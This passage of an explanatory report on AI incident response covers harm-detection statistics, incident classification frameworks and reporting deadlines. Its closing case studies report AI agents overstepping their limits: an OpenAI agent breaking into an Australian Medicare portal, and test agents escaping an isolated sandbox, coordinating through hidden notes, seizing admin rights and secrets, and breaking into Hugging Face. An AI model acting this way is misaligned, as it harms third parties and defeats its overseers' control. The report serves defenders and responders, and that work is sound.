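D3M is based on the idea that versions of a model which agree on familiar cases tend to diverge on cases their training did not prepare them for. With batches of 50 cases, it detected 99% of harmful shifts in images of lymph nodes, 74% in a set of everyday photographs and 69% in heart-disease records. With batches of ten, it detected 89%, 40% and 38%, respectively. The heart-disease results also varied widely between runs. On hospital records, D3M raised few alarms as patients changed after 2018, when accuracy barely fell. It did raise alarms when Nguyen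 and colleagues gave a model trained on adults under 53 enough patients of other ages.

At the 90% setting, about one batch in ten would raise a false alarm even if nothing had changed, so a team that checked daily would get one about every ten days. Nguyen and colleagues tested classifiers that choose from a fixed list, whereas a chatbot writes free text. The method also depends on the sampled versions disagreeing, and they will agree on any mistake they all learned from the same data.

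Safety classifiers are separate models that read outputs and flag categories such as abuse, private data or dangerous advice. They can check every output, but only for harms their makers thought of, and they make mistakes. The agent system in *When Errors Become Narratives* used a language model to criticise the previous day's outputs. It found real faults, including a fabrication, as well as two bugs of its own. It also once wrongly reported that a text had been cut short.

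Human reviewers can understand context that a classifier misses, but they can read only a small sample, so they can easily miss rare harms. Complaints and outside reports from customers, journalists or researchers cover harms that nobody at the company imagined, but they arrive late and only from people who noticed the harm and chose to report it. Some people like harmful output, as many users did with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

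No single signal has a strong record in practice. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that propose a monitoring method or tool, of which nine had evaluated it in live use and 45 gave no formal evaluation. Much of the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from vendors.

### Quality scores that rise as accuracy falls

A team that can't measure a model's accuracy may score the quality of its reasoning instead. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such scores give a warning. Three language models each went through 30 conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A separate program computed the exact answer.

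For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data for all the scores, the results were:

| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability (similar wording when the model answers again) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency (the same answer when it answers again) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (no contradiction between successive steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |

By the end, the model was wrong more than nine times in ten, and its answers were more alike than at the start. Şenol attributes this to the model's ability to reason smoothly and repeatedly from a wrong figure once it has adopted one. Accuracy stayed far higher when the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, so the questions did not cause the errors.

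Standard statistical detectors did little better. Accuracy began to fall in the first few turns, before a detector had enough data to establish a baseline. In simulations without that problem, a single 100-turn conversation was enough to reliably detect a fall in accuracy of about 0.5, but not a smaller one. Pooling 18 conversations lowered the smallest reliably detectable fall to 0.1.

The models were small and fairly old, and the tasks were arithmetic and record-keeping, so the size of the collapse may differ in current systems. Şenol also did not test every possible signal. The experiment still shows that a proxy score can look good while the model is failing, so a team should check a proxy against known errors before relying on it.

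### The cumulative-sum test

Once a team has a signal, it must decide how much of a rise is more than chance. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence until they justify an alarm. Applied to reviewed outputs, it works as follows:

1. Choose the normal rate of harmful outputs, q₀, and a higher rate worth catching, q₁.
2. Score each reviewed output by how much better the higher rate explains it. A harmful output scores ln(q₁/q₀), which is positive. A harmless one scores ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)), which is slightly negative.
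3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long good period cannot build up credit that hides a later change.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, b.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that for a given limit on false alarms, no method is the fastest for every moment of change. In 1971 Lorden therefore looked for the method with the shortest worst-case delay, and showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches that minimum as false alarms become rarer. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) reports that later work proved CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard if both rates are known.

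*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives two results that a team can use for planning. The average time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ observations. The average delay after a real change is about b/I observations, plus a correction, where I is the average evidence per observation. For yes-or-no observations, *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives the formula

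I = q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose a service produces 1 million outputs a day, and reviewers correctly classify a random 10,000 of them as harmful or harmless. They keep a running total that cannot fall below zero, adding 0.693 for each harmful output in the sample and subtracting about 0.001 for each harmless one. At the normal rate of 1 harmful output per 1,000, the day's ten harmful outputs add 6.9 and the rest subtract 10.0, so the total stays near zero. If the rate doubles to 2 per 1,000, 20 harmful outputs add 13.9 and the rest still subtract 10.0, so the total climbs by about 3.9 a day.

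The team sets the threshold at ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, which guarantees an average of at least 1 million reviewed outputs, or 100 days, before a false alarm. With I = 0.000387, detection takes 13.8/0.000387, or roughly 36,000 reviewed outputs, which is 3.6 days. The service produces 1,000 extra harmful outputs a day, so about 3,600 occur before the alarm. The correction raises the average delay to at most 4.2 days.

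The threshold is higher than necessary for harm this rare, because the guarantee is only a minimum and the real interval between false alarms would be far longer. If the team enters one count per day instead of 10,000 separate results, a threshold of ln(100), or 4.6, guarantees the same 100 days, and the alarm comes after about two days on average.

The size of the rise matters much more than the threshold. With the original threshold and a test tuned to each rise, the approximate results are:

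| Harmful outputs per 1,000 after the change | Reviewed outputs needed | Delay | Extra harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 127,500 | 12.8 days | 6,400 |
| 2 | 35,700 | 3.6 days | 3,600 |
| 5 | 3,400 | 8 hours | 1,400 |
| 10 | 980 | 2.4 hours | 880 |

The smallest rise adds only 500 harmful outputs a day, but it takes so long to distinguish from chance that it adds the largest total before the alarm goes off.

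The calculation assumes that the team knows the normal rate, the change is sudden, outputs are independent, and reviews are immediate and correct. The assumption about reviews is the weakest. If reviewers miss half the harmful outputs, the delay doubles to about 7 days. If they catch every harmful output but also flag 1% of the harmless ones, the delay grows to more than a month, because each day's ten genuine cases are mixed with 100 false ones.

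An automatic classifier with the same 1% error rate could still be faster, since it can read all 1 million outputs. With its threshold raised to keep the 100-day guarantee, it would detect the doubling in about ten hours. But if a new kind of customer question raised its error rate from 1% to 1.1%, the number of outputs it flagged would look almost the same as if harm had doubled. An alarm is therefore a good reason to start a human review, but only weak evidence of harm until the reviewers report.

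### Shortening the delay

A team can shorten the delay without hiring more reviewers by sampling high-risk uses more heavily. Suppose that questions about doses make up a tenth of the traffic and produce 80% of the harmful outputs. For these questions, the doubling is a rise from 8 to 16 harmful outputs per 1,000. Reviewers who read only these questions would detect it in about 11 hours instead of 3.6 days. If they spent half their time on them, detection would take about 21 hours, and they could use the other half to check the rest of the service, since the team can be wrong about where the risk lies.

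Complaints should be tracked statistically, as reviews are, by recording each one's time, model version, type of request and alleged harm, then counting similar complaints each day. If one harmful output in 200 leads to a complaint, a doubling from 1,000 harmful outputs a day to 2,000 raises the count from five complaints a day to ten. That gives half as much evidence per day as 10,000 perfect reviews, with very little work, as long as staff can separate these complaints from the rest. A customer-service desk that closes each complaint individually, with an apology and a refund, loses this information. Staff can also look for problems themselves, and *When Errors Become Narratives* recommends setting aside regular time for them to use the product as customers do.

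When a team releases a new version, it can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old one. A holiday, a news story or a wave of new customers affects both groups, so a difference in harm between them points to the new version. The team has to estimate two rates instead of comparing one with a known figure, so it needs three to four times as many reviews for the same certainty if it splits them evenly between the groups.

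A comparison group does not help if both versions do the same harm, and a company that rents its model may find that the supplier has withdrawn the old version. Keeping some users on the old version is also hard to justify if the new one fixes a known danger. For long conversations, Şenol suggests the easier method of asking the model the same question again without the conversation history to see whether the answer changes, though the experiment did not test this. Keeping the old version in service also means that the team can return to it, knowing it still works, if the new one turns out to be harmful.

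## Classifying the incident and meeting reporting deadlines

Once a review or a run of similar complaints suggests that a system is doing harm, responders have to classify the incident. The label affects how urgently colleagues treat the incident and who joins the response, and it can start a legal deadline. If the pharmacy chain's staff file the wrong doses under "customer complaints", nobody calls a pharmacist or checks whether a regulator expects a report. Microsoft warns that teams with no category for AI harms will file them under "other" and miss the warning signs.

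Responders have to classify an incident with little evidence and should expect to change the classification as they learn more. Most published classification schemes serve other people, such as researchers who study incidents afterwards and officials who need to know whether a law applies.

### What the main schemes sort

Security teams sort incidents by what happened to information. A breach of confidentiality exposes data to someone who should not see it, a breach of integrity changes data without permission, and a loss of availability keeps legitimate users out. These categories suit a stolen database but not the pharmacy chatbot, whose data nobody stole and whose service never stopped. A false answer might count as a failure of integrity, but the supplier was entitled to make the update that caused it.

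The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies AI events by whether harm has happened. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to actual harm, and an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Ongoing harm is both, since it has already hurt some people and threatens future users. A team that records only the incident may focus on the existing victims and leave the system running.

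The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection of its kind, includes alleged harms and near-harms as well as confirmed ones. Its editors label each causal claim as known, potential or unclear. This practice is worth copying because it lets responders log a suspicion without overstating it. The database depends on media reports, mostly in English, so it is of little use for spotting new incidents, but responders can search it for earlier cases of the same failure.

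Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) created a framework that sorts AI incidents by the harm they do, and the MIT AI Risk Repository later added measurable criteria to it. The combined scheme has ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and loss of privacy. Assessors score each category from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They don't add the scores, so an incident that does substantial harm in four categories rates no higher than level 3.

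A few schemes classify incidents by the response they need. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic losses of control into accidental ones, which call for automatic circuit-breakers, and adversarial ones, in which the AI system works against the people trying to contain it. Each type has three severity classes, matched to measures that range from isolating a system to shutting down power supplies. Few responders will ever need the upper classes, but matching each class to an action is a good principle for ordinary incidents too.

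### The April 2026 escalation framework

Gomez and colleagues set out to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. Their framework has three outcomes: escalate, which mobilises that response; alert, which passes on a warning or offers support; and discard, which means no international action. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor? If the link is unclear, the incident stays in the process while assessors look for more evidence.
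2. Is the system in scope? The framework itself excludes no field, although some laws exclude military systems.
3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? If so, escalate.
4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? If so, assess the related incidents together.
5. Has harm occurred in one of the MIT categories, and has it reached level 4 or 5? If so, escalate.
6. Does the harm cross borders, or does containing it require action in another country? If so, escalate. Some milder cases of spread lead to an alert.
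7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5 and could recur in other systems? If so, send an alert. Otherwise, discard.

The immediate triggers apply before anyone has confirmed harm. They cover expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without confirmed containment; and a developer that cannot confirm it can correct or shut down its system. In each case the time to intervene is short, severe harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has copied its weights but cannot see what the thief does with them. The stopping rule also supports acting before harm is confirmed, because even a modest probability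 justifies action when the possible harm is large enough.

The fourth criterion covers harm made up of many small events. Assessors group incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for a shared pattern of use and 90 days for the same behaviour in unrelated models, which takes longer to notice. A single company can reliably recognise only shared technical causes, because it cannot see its competitors' incidents.

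For irreversibility, Gomez and colleagues replace the usual yes-or-no question with four:

- Can anyone halt the process that produces the harm?
- Can the responsible company regain control of the system?
- Can it restore the earlier technical state, such as uncorrupted weights?
- Can society return to its earlier condition, for example in its trust in institutions?

At each layer, D is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). If control cannot be regained, D is 1 for the technical and social layers as well. Early in an incident nobody knows D, so assessors use the highest value consistent with the first reports and lower it later if the evidence allows. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, and it also supports stopping a system on weaker evidence when its harm may be irreversible.

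This is sensible advice for triage, but the four layers describe systems and societies and mostly leave out individuals. A company can halt its chatbot, regain control and restore the old version within an hour, but a child who received an adult dose may still have permanent injuries. Under the seventh criterion, assessors do estimate which harms are irreversible, and for most responders that estimate will matter more than the layers.

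### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented incidents, along with variants in which they changed details such as the number of countries affected.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian seeding of false stories into AI training data |
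| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The exercise showed that people can apply the criteria to real cases, and it exposed several faults. It cannot measure the framework's accuracy, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and there is no independent list of correct answers.

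Some results also conflict with the framework's own rules. Gomez and colleagues excluded the targeting systems because they were military, although their second criterion does not exclude any field. They also give two explanations of why the deepfakes escalated. In the first, the combined harm from millions of images (about 6,700 an hour at the peak) crosses the severity threshold. In the second, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reaches level 4 in any category, and both escalate only because they cross borders. If the second explanation is right, the severity scale hardly works for psychological harm and manipulation. The scale also does not account for who the victims are, so deepfakes of children scored the same as deepfakes of adults.

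The most useful finding for ongoing harm concerns what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This problem has no clear start or end, and it always crosses borders because ChatGPT is used worldwide. The sixth criterion would therefore require permanent escalation, and officials would soon stop paying attention. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which accept some fraud as a constant and raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed level.

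That would work for a sudden deterioration, but not for a product that has been harmful since its launch, because the harm is already part of the baseline. Someone first has to decide what level of harm is tolerable, and at present each developer decides for itself.

### What a responder needs to record

The main schemes record little of what a responder needs to know. Applying the stopping rule requires a harm rate and a probability, and choosing a remedy also requires knowing who is in danger and what harm will become permanent.

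| Scheme | Is the harm continuing? | How fast? | Who is exposed? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security categories | No | No | No | No |
| OECD definitions | No | No | No | Only in the gravest grade |
| AI Incident Database | No | No | People reportedly harmed | No |
| CSET and MIT scale | No | No | Indirectly, through severity | Only at the top levels |
| April 2026 framework | Yes | Not as a separate question | Countries and dependent systems | Yes |

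The most serious omission from severity scores is the rate of harm. An incident that has harmed 50 people over a year can receive the same score as one that has harmed 50 people in a few hours, although an hour's delay allows far more harm in the second case.

Suppose a state benefits office runs a chatbot that wrongly tells part-time workers they cannot claim a $90 weekly supplement. Every day, 20 eligible people believe it and do not apply. Nobody has hacked the chatbot, and it never goes offline.

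This is not an incident under the security categories, because no one has stolen or altered data and the service is available. The on-call security engineer would be following the team's rules by closing the ticket.

Under the OECD definitions, this is an incident because use of the system has led indirectly to financial harm. It would have been a hazard if an employee had found the error before any claimant relied on it.

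The case is a "discard" under the April 2026 framework. AI was a cause, but no immediate trigger applies, the financial loss probably rates level 3 at most, and no near miss has occurred. The harm is still accumulating, but only in one country. "Discard" means only that other governments need not get involved, but a busy official could easily take it to mean that the case is minor. If the same supplier's chatbot then misled a single claimant in a neighbouring country, the classification would change to "escalate", because the sixth criterion sets no minimum severity once harm has occurred in two countries.

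The office can't tell from these three results how quickly to act. It also needs to know how far back people can claim. Suppose the limit is four weeks. In the first four weeks, the office can repair all the harm by finding the people it misled. After eight weeks, they have permanently lost about $100,000 in total, and after twelve weeks about $400,000. By then, more than 1,100 people are past the limit, and each loses another $90 every week, even if the office has switched off the chatbot. Contacting them is therefore part of containment. An incident record with a field for "date on which the harm becomes permanent" would make this obvious on the first day.

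The same record should hold the estimated harm rate, the group exposed, the responders' confidence that the harm is real, and the time of the first credible sign. Most of these will be guesses at first, but a rough range, such as 5 to 50 people a day, is more useful than "medium severity", which two teams may interpret differently.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

Four sets of rules specific to AI matter most to companies that work in Europe and the United States. Other laws, such as those on medical devices or data breaches, may impose shorter deadlines for the same incident.

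| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline | Start of the clock | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 2 August 2026 on paper; high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 |
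| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | 1 January 2026 |
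| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Developer's knowledge of the incident | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
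- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines in the table. Providers may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

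The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it still applies from 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. This most likely means that few providers will owe an Article 73 report before those dates.

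Providers of many current AI systems may never have to file an incident report under the EU AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems on the market by 2 December 2027 are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance about the reporting duty in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission had still not published a final version by July 2026.

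The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice gives them a way to comply. Signatories to the code must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Of the four sets of rules, the code best fits an incident that is still doing harm.

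California's definition is much narrower. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm also counts when a "catastrophic risk" materialises, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The only category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer whose weights have been stolen may never learn whether anyone was hurt. New York's law largely follows California's but shortens the deadline.

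The benefits chatbot would probably fall outside all four, because it is not a frontier model and has injured nobody. In an EU country, lawyers could argue over whether it "evaluates" eligibility, which would make it high-risk, or only gives advice. They would then have to decide whether lost payments breach a fundamental-rights obligation, which few responders could settle in 15 days. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to replace such legal tests with measurable proxies before an incident occurs. For the chatbot, one might be the number of eligible people it has wrongly turned away.

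### When a company becomes aware

All of these deadlines run from the date the incident becomes known, not the date it began. If a system fails silently, those dates may be months apart, and people may disagree about when the incident became known.

In a hypothetical case, a high-risk system in the EU starts to give harmful answers on 1 March, after the rules have taken effect. A customer complains on 20 March. On 2 April, the number of complaints sets off an alarm, and on 9 April reviewers confirm that the answers are wrong. On 20 April, investigators link them to a particular person's injury. The 15-day reporting limit expires on 4 April, 17 April, 24 April or 5 May, depending on which of the four later events counts as becoming aware. The 4 April deadline is hard to defend if the complaint was vague and the system receives hundreds a week. The case for 5 May is also weak, because Article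 73 requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and the review on 9 April may well have shown that it was.

Under the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the reporting period began when a developer learned facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, her office described a duty to report within 72 hours of "determining" that an incident had occurred. A company that takes three weeks to decide whether an incident occurred could miss the deadline under the first wording but still meet it under the second.

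A hospital's help desk may hear about harm weeks before the company that built the model, and Article 73 mentions the deployer's awareness as well as the provider's. Contracts between deployers and providers should therefore set a deadline for passing on such reports. Any deadline that runs from when a company learns of harm also gives it a reason not to look too closely, since a developer that doesn't monitor its system will find little to report. Gomez and colleagues see the same problem for regulators, because developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it.

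The safest practice is to log the first credible sign, count the deadline from that moment, and send an incomplete report if the deadline arrives before the cause is known. Waiting to find the cause before reporting is a mistake, just as it is before containment. Reporting early also gives investigators more freedom, because Article 73 forbids a provider to alter the system during its investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Saving a copy of the system and its logs before any change would make that rule easier to follow in an emergency.

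### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it found a way to run its own instructions on the portal's server and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

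Nobody noticed the break-in for almost two months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message a day and a half later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening.

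Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour reporting limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. Probably neither American law would have required a report, since New York's was not yet in force and nobody was injured. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer to covering the incident, but a report to EU authorities would not have warned the Australian government.

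The agent's own access seems to have been brief, so this was not the usual sort of ongoing harm. But the weakness it found stayed open for 88 days, including more than a month after OpenAI knew of it, and anyone else could have used it. In the OECD's terms, OpenAI reported an incident late and, more seriously, left a hazard in place. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

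Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Its staff had also seen the matter as "a technical situation", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, and so had looked for technical counterparts instead of ministers. It is understandable that OpenAI wanted more facts, since it was reviewing billions of runs and a false alarm to a foreign government would have been embarrassing. But Services Australia could have started protecting itself with just the name of the portal and the route the agent took.

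Jo Briskey, who chairs Australia's parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Kwon apologised and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

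Services Australia also made a classification error when it rated the incident "low" in impact, and its briefing for the minister three days later repeated the rating. The rating was defensible by the usual security test, because no personal data seemed to have leaked. But it did not reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, which mattered to many people outside the agency's security team. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. By then a minister's adviser was already suggesting that the agency brief the institute, because people would ask when the institute had been told.

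The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The company has started monitoring training runs in real time and notifying those affected by an incident before it fully understands what happened. When an agent broke into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours.

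## Deciding who can stop the system, and when

A company can classify an incident correctly and report it on time while the system keeps doing harm. Someone has to decide to stop it, and people who notice a problem often wait for someone else to decide. For example, an engineer waits for a manager's approval while the manager waits for more evidence. An escalation rule sets in advance who will decide and by when.

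### What an escalation rule contains

A usable rule has four parts: a trigger, a named decision-maker, a time limit, and a default that applies if nobody decides. For the pharmacy chatbot, the rule might be that when two pharmacists confirm a wrong dose on the same day, the pharmacist on call has 30 minutes to decide whether the chatbot may keep answering questions about doses. If she hasn't decided by then, the on-call engineer switches those answers off.

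The trigger for deciding whether to stop the system should be one that anyone on duty can recognise. "Serious concern about safety" is a poor trigger, because two people can argue for hours over whether a concern is serious. The decision should belong to a role that someone fills at all hours, with a deputy, and whoever is in that role needs the technical access to carry it out. The time limit for the decision should run from the alert, because a limit that starts with the first meeting gives everyone a reason to postpone the meeting.

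The default, meaning what happens if nobody decides, is the easiest part to leave out. If a company hasn't agreed on one, the system keeps running while the decision-maker is asleep or undecided.

It makes sense to let many people stop a system but only a few restart it, because a mistaken stop usually interrupts service for a few hours, while a mistaken restart brings the harm back. The exception is where stopping the system is itself dangerous, as in a hospital.

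AI companies already have formal rules about who makes larger decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the policies' shared features. Those conditions depend on what a model is capable of. An on-call engineer handling an incident at night can't wait for a committee and needs a rule based on what the model has just done.

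### Continuing or pausing by default

A company can let a system keep running unless someone proves harm, or pause it unless someone shows that the alert is false. These defaults lead to different decisions only when the alert is still unexplained at the end of the time limit, which is likely to happen often when a system does harm without failing.

Suppose the company with the billing agent receives 100 urgent alerts a year, and five are real. Pausing the agent at every alert would be wasteful, but if responders first spend 30 minutes on each one, they may be able to rule out 85 of the 95 false alarms. That leaves 15 alerts, including the five real ones, so the chance that any one of them is real rises from 5% to 33%. With six hours of diagnosis still ahead, this is above the 23% threshold at which stopping the agent becomes cheaper. Pausing for all 15 costs about $1 million, while letting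 the agent run through the five real incidents costs $1.5 million.

If the responders can clear only 45 of the false alarms, 55 alerts remain, each with a 9% chance of being real. Pausing for all of them costs $3.7 million and prevents the same $1.5 million of harm. Pausing by default is worth the money only if responders can quickly recognise most false alarms or if each pause is cheap. A pause that affects one internal experiment costs much less than one that shuts out every customer.

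The calculation also assumes that responders never dismiss a real alert, but false alarms make them more likely to do so. Someone who has just cleared 19 false alarms will probably look less carefully at the twentieth alert, an effect known as alert fatigue. If the system continues by default, a tired responder can ignore the alert by doing nothing. If it pauses by default, the responder has to declare the alarm false, which leaves a record that others can check. However, colleagues who lose work with every pause will press for a quick all-clear or a less sensitive monitor. A company can resist some of this pressure by having a second person recheck a sample of cleared alarms and by pausing only the job that set off the alert.

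Neither default helps if no alarm goes off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and went looking for the answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, which was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

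OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed chronology. The main alerts and decisions were:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave each other notes on an internal software server and reach the internet; a team at OpenAI notices both by late May | Training and testing continue |
| 27 June | A monitor detects agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run |
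| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the server crash | Responders open a security incident, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server is in use | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI has noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
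| 19 July | A monitor detects unusual use of the server's credentials | Responders start to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI makes the link, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym completely |
| 25 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and inference (use) of the main model |

The decision of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as both a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The agents had also gained administrator rights on the server one day earlier, but the responders apparently did not discover this until July.

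On 5 July, the responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They opened the incident at 19:50 UTC, and a rebuilt server was online less than six hours later. They had blocked the weakness they knew about, but soon after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, the agents had found another way to reach the internet. By the evening of 11 July, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. They eventually ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

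The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI store and took over the machine beneath one of its research servers. Responders then extended the shutdown to the whole test and finally to the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July they found another saved version still in light use and shut it down too. An order to stop a model can miss copies unless someone can list every one that is running.

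### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

Several people at OpenAI had seen important parts of the problem before the break-in, but they worked in different teams. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that one internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The on-call responders found the message board again on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were unaware of the board, or at least of its significance. The rebuild then wiped the board as a side effect, removing the most visible sign that agents in separate tests were working together.

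Each warning also had an ordinary explanation. In a hacking test, a network scan can look like a normal part of the test. The engineers who maintain a server deal with a crash, and the security team deals with stolen administrator's rights by finding the weakness and closing it. OpenAI accepts that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. None covered a group of agents that persistently tried to get around their limits, so responders fixed the server and gave the same agents access to it again.

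The response became much stronger only when a service failed. On 27 June, agents were already misusing the server and OpenAI let the run continue. On 5 July, the server was down, and within hours responders had taken it out of use, revoked credentials and begun a rebuild. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* highlights the same sequence. The danger had grown in those eight days, but people acted because of the outage, a problem engineering teams know how to handle. Once the server worked again, there no longer seemed to be a reason for urgency.

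The decision of 27 June probably looked better at the time than it does now. Nobody had seen a group of AI agents break into another company on its own initiative, and OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the staff's advice. Still, the run was an internal test with no customers, so pausing it would only have wasted some computing time and annoyed some researchers. With so little to lose, even a modest suspicion would have justified a pause under the stopping rule.

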